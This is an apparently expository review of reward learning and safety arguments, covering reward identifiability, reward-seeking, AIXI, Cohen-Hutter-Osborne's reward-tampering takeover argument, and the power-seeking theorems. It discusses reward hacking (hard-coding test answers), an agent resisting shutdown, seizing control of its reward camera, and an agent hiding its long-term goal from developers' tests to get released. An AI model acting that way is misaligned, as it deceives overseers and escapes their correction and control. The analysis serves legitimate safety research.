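In a single known environment, even more reward functions fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which ones. A reward function fits if each state can be assigned a number Ψ(s) so that the average reward is Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′) for every optimal action and less than that for every other action. For example, if Ψ is zero everywhere, stepping right can have a reward of 0 and stepping left −1. The robot's behavior is therefore optimal both for going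 right and for pressing the button, and no amount of watching it in this corridor can distinguish the two goals.

Watching the agent learn may not reveal its motivation either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the extra rewards γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-table entries. The two make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad category of policies they behave identically.

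An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always chooses the best action. Skalse and colleagues studied agents that choose randomly, with odds that depend on how much better one action is than another. The optimal policy under an entropy bonus behaves this way. Such an agent's behavior determines its reward except for additions of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and changes that keep each action's average reward the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result. For example, a robot that chooses once between bin and button, with an entropy bonus of strength 0.1, goes to the button 97% of the time. Multiplying the logarithm of those odds by 0.1 gives the difference in value, 0.35. The calculation works only if the evaluator knows the strength of the bonus and training has converged. As mistakes become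 rarer, this evidence disappears, so an agent closer to the optimum can be harder to interpret than a worse one.

The remaining ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose that in training, the action "submit" sends a program to a human reviewer half the time and to an automatic checker the other half. Three reward functions give 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and −5 and 6 for human and automatic review, respectively. Submitting is worth 0.5 on average under each of them, so agents pursuing any of the three would behave identically. If every program then goes to the human reviewer, submitting is worth 1, 0 or −5, depending on the reward function. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a new environment changes the transition probabilities of some actions, any values can be chosen for those actions and some reward function that is indistinguishable in training will assign them.

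Changing the environment also helps resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, for problems with an entropy bonus, behavior under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments identifies the reward. In the corridor, lowering γ to 0.8 separates the two reward functions in the table. Under the original rewards, the button is worth only 0.14 from the start, so the robot should go to the bin. Under the changed rewards, it should still go right, because every other route carries a penalty. An evaluator usually can't change a trained agent's discount factor but can change its surroundings.

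### Selection for reward and everything that accompanies it

In Turner's example, the rewarded goal is also the only red object. Policy-gradient updates use the reward received after each action but not the rule that produced it. Suppose designers train a network three times with the same random seed, rewarding it in one run for reaching the goal, in another for reaching the red object, and in the third for doing both. If the goal and the red object always coincide, the rewards are the same in every episode and the three runs end with identical parameters. The designers' description of the reward therefore does not determine which of the three the network pursues, which depends on the network's initial parameters and how it generalizes.

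The same applies to reward itself. If the reward counter rises exactly when the robot puts trash in a can, training does not favor a policy that aims to raise the counter over one that aims to put trash in cans.

Even when training favors a motivation close to reward-seeking, there are several such motivations the policy could have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seekers as one of several kinds of agent that pursue something closely tied to how training selects them, and it argues that reward-seekers have no special status among these. One kind seeks reward on the current episode, and another seeks the return on the individual action. In the corridor at γ = 0.85, the first would walk to the button for a total reward of 10, while the second would take the bin because the button's discounted reward is only 0.46.

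### What an agent with many goals must know

Optimal behavior does require some inner structure when the agent can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the policy of any such agent contains an approximate model of its environment, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. They assume that:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
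- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the full state and never acts at random.
- The agent receives a goal as an input, and for every goal up to depth n it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

A goal here is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of such conditions, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

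If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate that the policy determines is within

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

of P. With δ = 0.1 and n = 100, a transition with a probability of 0.5 comes out within 0.075. One with a probability of 0.01 comes out within 0.015, so the agent might treat it as impossible. At n = 10,000 the first error falls to 0.0075.

The proof uses a procedure that recovers the model from the policy. Suppose the corridor is slippery, so a step to the right from some position succeeds only 70% of the time, and an evaluator wants to find this number by giving the robot goals.

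1. The evaluator sets an either-or goal. The robot must either begin by stepping left and then have at most k successes in 20 tries at the slippery step, or begin by stepping right and then have more than k.
2. The robot can't influence how many tries succeed, so its only real decision is which of the two to bet on. Its first move reveals the bet.
3. The evaluator repeats this for every k from 0 to 20. For k = 13, the chance of at most 13 successes is 39%, so the robot should bet on more. For k = 14, the chance of at most 14 is 58%, so it should bet on at most 14.
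4. The bet changes at k = 14, and 14/20 is 0.7.

A near-optimal robot with δ = 0.2 may choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance is at least 80% of the better one's. No k meets this condition, so the robot still switches bets at k = 14. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 13, 14 or 15, which gives estimates between 0.65 and 0.75.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But the average error of the recovered model shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

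The theorem gives no evidence that the agent wants reward, because the environment in the proof has no reward function. The agent receives its goals from outside, and the evaluator must know them to recover the model. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. They also point out that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not how the agent uses it.

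If the environment includes the computer that assigns reward, a sufficiently capable agent's policy should encode how its actions affect that computer. A reward-seeker would need this knowledge, but so would an agent that took care not to interfere with the computer.

The theorem does not apply to agents with a single fixed task, such as the corridor robot. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step.

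### Extensions and a criticism

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with stochastic policies and to partially observed environments, as long as δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals needed, so that each is a choice between only two sequences. Suppose that a deterministic, optimal agent prefers betting on three successes in a row to betting on one failure, but prefers betting on one failure to betting on four successes in a row. If p is the chance of success, then p³ is at least 1 − p and p⁴ is at most 1 − p, so p is between 0.68 and 0.72. Longer sequences narrow the range.

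The result is weaker than it sounds under partial observation, because the best policy for these goals moves at random after its first action, so the agent needs only the probability in question and some arithmetic. Cifuentes adds that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than the true state, and might fail if the agent loses something by taking longer.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumption of uniform competence is unrealistic. They prove that no suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal can keep δ below 1 at every depth. Errors compound, so an agent that achieves each condition 99% as often as the best agent succeeds only half as often on a sequence of 69 conditions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds at any fixed depth, but their conclusion that greater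 depth gives an arbitrarily accurate model applies to few real agents.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. With a 1% failure rate on such goals at depth 100, their bound limits the error to 0.008 for a transition with probability 0.5, compared with 0.071 from the original theorem. But their algorithm needs the true probability as an input to check the agent against, so an evaluator can use it only for transitions that are already well understood.

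### When training forces sensitivity to reward

If reward and the intended task never come apart in training, ignoring reward costs an agent nothing. The cost rises with the share of episodes in which they do come apart. Suppose that doing the task earns 1 in ordinary episodes. In a fraction f of episodes, which show some visible sign, the task earns 0 and a different action earns 1. Compare three agents:

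- The task-seeker always does the task.
- The reward-seeker works out which action the grader will reward and takes it. Working this out uses up time and sometimes goes wrong, which costs it 0.01 per episode on average.
- The rule-follower does the task unless it has learned a specific response to the sign. It has learned responses to half of the exceptions.

| Share of exceptions, f | Task-seeker | Reward-seeker | Rule-follower |
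|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 2% | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.950 |

When there are no exceptions, the reward-seeker performs worst of the three. It overtakes the task-seeker when exceptions exceed 1% of episodes and the rule-follower when they exceed 2%.

An evaluator can use the measured gap to rule out agents that ignore reward. An agent that ignores every exception falls short of the maximum by f times the loss in each exception, so an agent with a smaller gap must respond to at least some of them. With 10% exceptions, an agent that earns 0.99 cannot be a pure task-seeker. But it need not be a reward-seeker, since a rule-follower that responds to 90% of the exceptions also earns 0.99. With 1% exceptions, all three agents are within 0.01 of the maximum, and a small gap rules out none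 of them.

The argument works only if the agent can recognize the exceptions. Otherwise the best policy is to do the task every time, as in the earlier example where the agent can't tell flawed graders from the others.

A reward rule that changes between episodes also makes the best policy sensitive to that rule. If the prompt describes the grading, the best policy has to depend on the description, but an agent that simply follows written instructions would depend on it too. If the agent can learn the rule only from rewards earlier in the episode, the best policy has to use those rewards as information, but the agent may still treat them as clues to the rule and not as a goal.

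### The reply that understanding favors reward-seeking

The strongest argument that training will go beyond rules is Paul Christiano's reply to Turner. He argues that a system that understands its situation scores higher by choosing what it expects to earn reward. He also holds that reward and task completion will sometimes differ unless designers take extraordinary care, so f is above zero in practice. A system that chooses by expected reward can handle every such exception without a separate rule for each.

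The two-action calculation from the section on policy gradients gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose the network chooses between two ways of thinking, reward-seeking and task-seeking, and starts with a 1% chance of reward-seeking. Reaching 99% took 108 units of time when the difference in return was 1. The time is inversely proportional to that difference, so it is 1,200 units when f is 10% and 10,800 when f is 2%. When f is below 1%, training makes reward-seeking rarer. A long run could therefore amplify a small advantage, although a real network doesn't switch between two separate ways of thinking.

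Turner replied that a higher score explains why reward-seeking would be favored, but not how training would produce it. Wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous fitness advantage, but no series of mutations leads to them. When training reinforces an agent for moving toward a maze's exit, the network must already distinguish exits from walls, so the update strengthens those features. But the network doesn't need to compute anything about the register that holds the reward.

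Christiano's counterexample was GPT-3, which learned to process the meanings of words although it presumably began with statistical associations. Turner answered that a language model learning from text gets exact gradients toward the correct output, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. But Turner accepted that selection can work without anyone knowing the mechanism if the trait already varies among the candidates.

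This condition makes the wolf analogy weak for pretrained language models. Because of what they learned in pretraining, some of their samples probably contain reasoning about what a grader wants, which training can then select for. A network that starts from random parameters may not produce such samples.

An appendix on the blog Cold Takes describes evidence that would count against the selection argument. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognizing red. They would then reward it for approaching red objects and correctly predict that it would do something else, such as approach purple ones. Repeated demonstrations of this in many domains would substantially change the author's views.

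### Learning to learn from reward

Turner's argument is restricted to model-free policy-gradient methods, but the writer Gwern argued that even these can train a network that itself learns from reward. In Gwern's example, a network chooses between two arms, one of which pays off. A simple network with no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left arm and keeps pulling left if the arms are swapped after training. A second network has memory, sees its past rewards, and is trained the same way on arms that swap from time to time. Once trained, it switches arms after a few failures, even though its parameters no longer change.

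The best such network must switch arms once recent failures make it more likely than not that the arms have swapped. Suppose the good arm pays off 75% of the time, the bad arm pays off 25% of the time, and the arms have a 1% chance of swapping after each pull. Each failure triples the odds that the agent is on the bad arm. After ten wins in a row followed by three failures, the chance that the arms have swapped is 35%, so the agent should stay. After a fourth failure it is 61%, so the agent should switch. An agent that always pulls the same arm wins only half the time in the long run, so training on many swaps strongly favors tracking reward.

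Gwern concluded that a trained system may plan for reward even if the training algorithm does not. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people who plan to win at Go. Gwern also noted that the reverse can happen, since training can compress a long calculation into a quick rule. The rule "switch after four straight failures" comes close to the best policy here without representing any probabilities.

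This objection shows that model-free training can produce an agent that represents past rewards and uses them. It doesn't show that the agent values reward for its own sake, because the task in this example is to get the payoff, so no choice could distinguish valuing reward from trying to do the task. The example also requires the network to receive its rewards as input while it acts. Language models usually don't receive the score for an answer before training updates them, but a coding agent that runs tests gets similar feedback as it works.

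### Testing a particular agent

An evaluator can test the fourth link in four steps:

1. List the goals and rules that would have produced the agent's behavior in training, including the task, reward, and whatever else went along with reward.
2. Estimate how often training episodes separated each goal from reward, and what the agent could see in those episodes.
3. Multiply that frequency by the loss per episode and rule out any goal whose cost exceeds the agent's measured gap.
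4. Put the agent in new situations where the remaining goals favor different actions.

For example, suppose a coding model has a gap of 0.03, and 4% of its training problems had visibly flawed tests that only a hard-coded answer could pass. A model that always wrote honest programs would have a gap of at least 0.04, so the evaluator can conclude that this model did not. Its goal could still be either to pass the tests or to get a high score. To tell which, the evaluator needs episodes in which the model can do one without the other.

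Turner made the same distinction in 2025, arguing that hard-coding the answers to tests is an unintended solution to the task and not evidence that a model values the reward signal. Turner would count a system as a reward optimizer if, in varied settings, it chose to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time and also tried to influence the signal itself. This behavior would have to result from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward.

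A model's written reasons are ambiguous too. The sentence "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be loose language for doing well, a phrase about AI that the model learned in pretraining, a plan to get reward as a means to another goal, or a statement of what the model values.

An agent that consistently chose reward over the task would be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, but this would not show that it values reward terminally. An agent that wants trash put away may choose reward to protect that goal if it knows that low reward will lead training to change it. An evaluator could test for this by offering the same choice in a setting where reward no longer leads to updates. An agent that values reward terminally should still choose reward, while one that chose reward to protect its goal should return to putting away trash if it believes the updates have stopped.

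## Decide when reasoning from unlimited training is sound

Many arguments about advanced AI start with an agent that has unlimited training or computing power and apply the conclusion to real systems. Real training runs violate the conditions of the convergence theorems and stop short of the limit. The ideal agent can still be a good guide to real systems if the conclusion depends only on properties they share.

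### AIXI

The purest ideal agent is AIXI, which considers every computable environment. Marcus Hutter's overview, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from an agent that knows the probabilities of its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI has to do without that knowledge. To choose an action, it would:

1. List every computer program that, given its past actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards it has received.
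2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits.
3. For each possible plan, add up the rewards that the programs predict, multiplied by their weights.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, and start again after the next observation.

A program that is 10 bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. No computer can carry out this procedure, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all.

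AIXI maximizes reward by construction, as Turner accepts. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the arguments that such an agent would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to control its reward.

Some conclusions about AIXI depend on details of its mathematical definition. Some of the programs AIXI uses to model its environment stop producing output, and AIXI in effect treats this as a death that gives a reward of 0 forever. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that the agent's attitude to death depends on the range of rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death the best outcome, because it is still worth 0 while an agent that used to expect 0.7 per step now expects −0.3. In an ordinary continuing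 task, the same subtraction would not change the optimal policy. A prediction that advanced AI will protect itself "because AIXI would" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of reward range.

AIXI is also separate from its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with an agent that is part of its world. Such an agent also faces internal threats, such as a subroutine that starts to pursue its own goal.

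### Six assumptions behind reward tampering

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider what an advanced agent would conclude about the source of its reward. In their main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's past data: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number the camera sees, so the agent will have a reason to control the camera and to stop anyone from interfering.

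In an interview for a podcast, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the six assumptions that lead from this example to a takeover, and several cases in which they fail:

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed policy can do well |
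| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed not to; Cohen has designed one |
| It does not consider the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start | Chess programs, for which "winning gives reward" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Experiments are cheap | Short-sighted agents, which have little time to profit from the result |
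| Some available plan would give it enough power to control its reward, and it can find that plan | Agents with very limited actions |
| It can beat less capable agents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win | Agents not much more capable than the people who oppose them |

A calculation shows how the third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by doing its job and would earn 1 per step if it controlled the camera. The experiment costs one step's reward, and if the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can take control immediately afterwards. With probability p for the camera hypothesis, the experiment pays if

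p × 0.5γ/(1−γ) > 0.5, or p > (1−γ)/γ

The agent runs the experiment only if the probability it gives the camera hypothesis exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.1% at γ = 0.999, 1% at γ = 0.99 and 11% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 the experiment is never worth running. If the agent weighted hypotheses as AIXI does, and the camera hypothesis took 7 more bits to describe than the alternative, its probability would be 1/129, or 0.8%. The agent would then run the experiment at γ = 0.999 but not at γ = 0.99. In reality taking control would be slower and riskier, which raises the thresholds.

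Cohen doubts that the argument applies to somewhat less advanced agents. An agent that tampers with its reward but cannot take over will be shut down, so tampering is a poor way to earn long-term reward.

Cohen also answered Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. An agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it could interfere with that observation. Cohen thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. But Cohen accepts that a chess program may simply aim to win, and describes this as a very strong built-in bias toward one hypothesis about reward. They therefore disagree largely about whether training on broad tasks produces an agent that meets the argument's first three assumptions.

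### Optimal policies and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a state as the average optimal value an agent can get from it across many possible reward functions, excluding the state's own reward and rescaling by (1−γ)/γ. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there has a power of n/(n+1), the expected highest of n such rewards.

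They prove that in many environments where people can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. For example, suppose that an agent can accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on, which leads to an intermediate state and then to a choice of nine states where it can remain. With random rewards as above, the share of reward functions for which staying on is optimal is

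0.5 × (1−γ) + 0.9 × γ

This gives 50% at γ = 0, 86% at γ = 0.9 and 90% as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues leave the step from optimal policies to trained ones to future work.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, then showed that the result does not require optimality. Their condition is retargetability, meaning that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose a utility function assigns 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders and a fruit gets it in the other four, so an agent that picks the best outcome survives twice as often as it dies.

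The general proof works by counting. Suppose that, for every setting that leads to death, rearranging its values gives n settings that lead to survival, and no two death settings share any of these. Then there are at least n times as many survival settings as death settings. The proof doesn't require the agent to choose well. An agent that dies when a number from 1 to 6 is 1, and survives otherwise, also meets the condition, but one that heads for the ghost under every setting does not.

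### Defenses of the ideal

A commenter on a later essay by Turner recalled that researchers studied optimal agents partly because it would be worrying if they could not understand even those, and partly because global optima are easier to reason about than the points where training actually stops. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended this method as "unbounded analysis." He argues that if nobody can describe how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, the obstacle is a lack of understanding rather than speed. His example is chess, where Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, long before any program played well.

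Predictions that assume unlimited training may also become more accurate as systems improve. A Go program that makes fewer mistakes is more like a perfect player, so predictions about perfect play should fit it better. In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant argues that a safe design should stay safe if the system becomes more capable than its designers expected, and imagining unlimited capability is a quick way to find designs that would not. He also argues that safety should not depend on the agent being nearly perfect, because such a design will fail while the agent is still imperfect.

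Idealized arguments also make disagreements more precise. Cohen says the 2022 argument moves uncertainty about the future into its assumptions, so people can dispute each one separately. A developer could then violate one of them, for example by building a short-sighted agent.

### Objections and replies

Turner now rejects much of this work, including Turner's own. The essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says that the idea of reward maximization led Turner to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power, and it treats the two papers above as irrelevant counting arguments. Its main evidence comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong on most other problems, so someone counting functions would expect the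 network to fail on new ones, but it learned to add. We therefore can't infer how likely training is to produce an agent with a given property from the number of possible agents that have it.

A critical commenter replied that counting is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else. Deep learning does better in arithmetic than counting predicts because researchers spent decades selecting methods that generalize, but nobody has shown that the same methods favor the goals their designers intended. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and concludes that they do not establish the kind of convergence on power that arguments for existential risk require.

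Other replies to Turner's essay concerned which systems it covers. One commenter described an AI trained for an extremely long time on rewarded outcomes, with long chains of reasoning, until it pursues goals in many settings. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because "you train for agency, you might well get agency." The essay was mainly about pretrained models with light training on human feedback, and developers have since relied much more on outcome rewards.

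The critical commenter also rejected the hope that imperfect training makes an AI safer. A faulty navigation system does not make a rocket aimed at the Moon likely to land on Mars. Another commenter accepted the general point but saw an exception for reward tampering, since an agent that understands tampering might avoid it and so never learn to want it. The critical commenter replied that such an agent would simply have some other unintended goal. Evidence that an agent will not reach the reward-maximizing policy is therefore not evidence that it will do what people intended.

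### Predicting motivations before the limit

Some AI safety researchers now predict AI motivations from selection in training without assuming that selection has finished. Redwood Research's work on fitness-seekers is one example. Its basic principle is that a pattern of thinking gains influence if the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. As in Bayesian updating, the outcome also depends on how common each pattern was initially.

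Suppose, for illustration, that a model acts on one of three motivations. Following its instructions earns 0.95 on average, following instructions with many learned exceptions earns 0.98, and seeking reward earns 1. Each exact training step multiplies the odds between two motivations by e^(strength × difference in reward), as in the section on training objectives. The shares then develop as follows:

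| Total strength of training | Instructions | Instructions with exceptions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 100 | 21% | 43% | 35% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 14% | 86% |

Reasoning from unlimited training predicts the reward-seeker, which is correct only in the last row. In the third row, the most common motivation is neither the most common one at the start nor the most common one at the end. The example makes this reasoning look more accurate than it would be for a real network, which would have to develop a motivation before training could strengthen it.

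Training is also not the only selection step, because developers test a model and may retrain or discard it. For instance, they could credibly offer it a high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motivation, while an agent with a hidden long-term goal would refuse in order to be released. The motivation that earns the most reward in training may therefore not be the one the released model has.

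### Five tests for a limit claim

An evaluator should first ask which quantity goes to infinity. AlphaZero-type programs search through possible moves, and with unlimited search they would play perfectly however poor their networks were. A commenter on Turner's essay concluded that such programs do optimize reward directly. Turner replied that most of their strength comes from the network, since AlphaZero plays extremely well without search. The guarantee for unlimited search holds, but KataGo still lost to the cyclic attack when it examined ten million positions per move. Unlimited search, unlimited training and unlimited network size are different limits, and a theorem about one does not cover the others. "Unlimited capability" is even vaguer, because it does not specify what developers would increase.

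The order of limits matters when two quantities change together. If an exploit has a fixed chance of appearing in each sample, enough samples will eventually include it. But suppose each new generation of models trains on ten times as many samples, while better security makes the exploit a hundred times rarer. If the first generation trains on 10 million samples and the exploit has a one in 10 million chance of appearing in each, the run finds it 63% of the time. The next generation finds it about 10% of the time, and the one after that 1%. Each generation would be certain to find the exploit with unlimited training, yet the chance that its actual run finds it falls toward zero. Similarly, a KL penalty that shrinks to zero leads to a different policy from training with no penalty.

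A conclusion about a limit is nearly true close to it when the property changes gradually, but some properties hold only at the limit. The share of goals that favor avoiding shutdown rises smoothly with the discount factor γ, so a statement about γ = 1 is nearly true at γ = 0.99. By contrast, no finite amount of training guarantees that a model with a softmax policy never makes a given mistake, because the policy still gives every action some probability. If the mistake has a probability of 0.1%, the model will make it about a thousand times in a million uses.

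A limit matters in practice only if a system approaches it fast enough to get close during its lifetime. Plain softmax policy gradient closes its gap to the optimal policy at a rate of only 1/t, and some guarantees give no rate at all. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proves that its agent earns less than a human mentor by any fixed margin only finitely many times, but that could still mean a trillion times. The later version by Cohen and colleagues proves, under an assumption, that the agent "eventually" learns that acting on the outside world will not affect its reward, and so has no incentive to do so. This safety guarantee has the same weakness, because it does not by itself show how the agent behaves before then.

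The model's earlier goals may also stop training from reaching the limit. Suppose a model initially tries some form of tampering once in 1,000 samples. At that rate, a run of 10 million samples would include about 10,000 attempts. But real training does not force a model to try everything, so if the model comes to understand that tampering would change its goals, it may avoid tampering for the rest of the run. A model that wanted to be changed could instead seek out such samples.

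### A claim that fails

Convergence guarantees describe what happens as the number of training samples for a single model in a fixed environment goes to infinity. Developers stop training, change the environment and start new models, so no real run approaches this limit. The guarantees therefore don't show that any model will take control of its reward if it trains for long enough, even if doing so is the optimal policy.

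The claim also fails the test of gradual approach. Suppose that ordinary work earns a reward of 0.9, a successful takeover earns 1, and a failed attempt earns 0 because people shut the model down. Attempts earn more than ordinary work on average only if they succeed more than 90% of the time. A model whose attempts succeed half the time averages 0.5 from them, so training makes attempts rarer, and the model gets less practice at the behavior it needs to reach the optimum. If a takeover requires many exact steps, the time needed to find them by trial and error grows exponentially with the number of steps. A model that foresees what training would do to it may also avoid attempts altogether.

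The failure of this claim does not refute Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, because their agent reaches the takeover by forming hypotheses and planning, and a good enough planner could succeed on its first attempt. An evaluator worried about such a planner should look for direct evidence of the first two assumptions, such as whether a model runs experiments to find out how its grader works. The limit claim is much stronger for small exploits, because a coding model that hard-codes the answer to one flawed test gets the reward immediately, and each success makes the next one more likely.

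### A claim that survives

The claim that most goals favor avoiding shutdown began as a theorem about optimal policies, but it does not depend on optimality. In the example with nine options and γ = 0.9, staying on is optimal for 86% of reward functions. Averaged over reward functions, an agent that makes the optimal choice 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random between shutdown and staying on will stay on 79% of the time. An agent that makes the optimal choice half the time still stays on 68% of the time. The tendency weakens gradually as the agent gets worse, so the fact that real agents are not optimal is a weak objection to the claim.

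Instead of unlimited training, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires that changing the training reward changes what the trained agent does, which evaluators can investigate in a finite system. They could train copies of a model on tasks that reward different outcomes, including accepting shutdown, and see whether each copy's choices follow its reward. If every copy accepts shutdown whatever its reward, the model resembles the agent that always heads for the ghost, and the theorem does not apply. Pretraining might make a model defer to people strongly enough to behave this way, although a copy trained hard enough on other rewards might stop deferring. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget.

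The theorem cannot predict whether a particular system will avoid shutdown, because it gives equal weight to rearranged versions of a reward function, whereas developers choose theirs with care and may reward accepting shutdown. Even if 90% of possible reward functions favored avoiding shutdown, the developers' own could be among the other 10%. Counting reward functions also does not show which goal a network will learn from the reward it gets, as Turner later objected. An evaluator can therefore use the result to reject the argument that imperfect agents have no reason to avoid shutdown, but needs evidence about the actual training to estimate how likely a given model is to avoid it.
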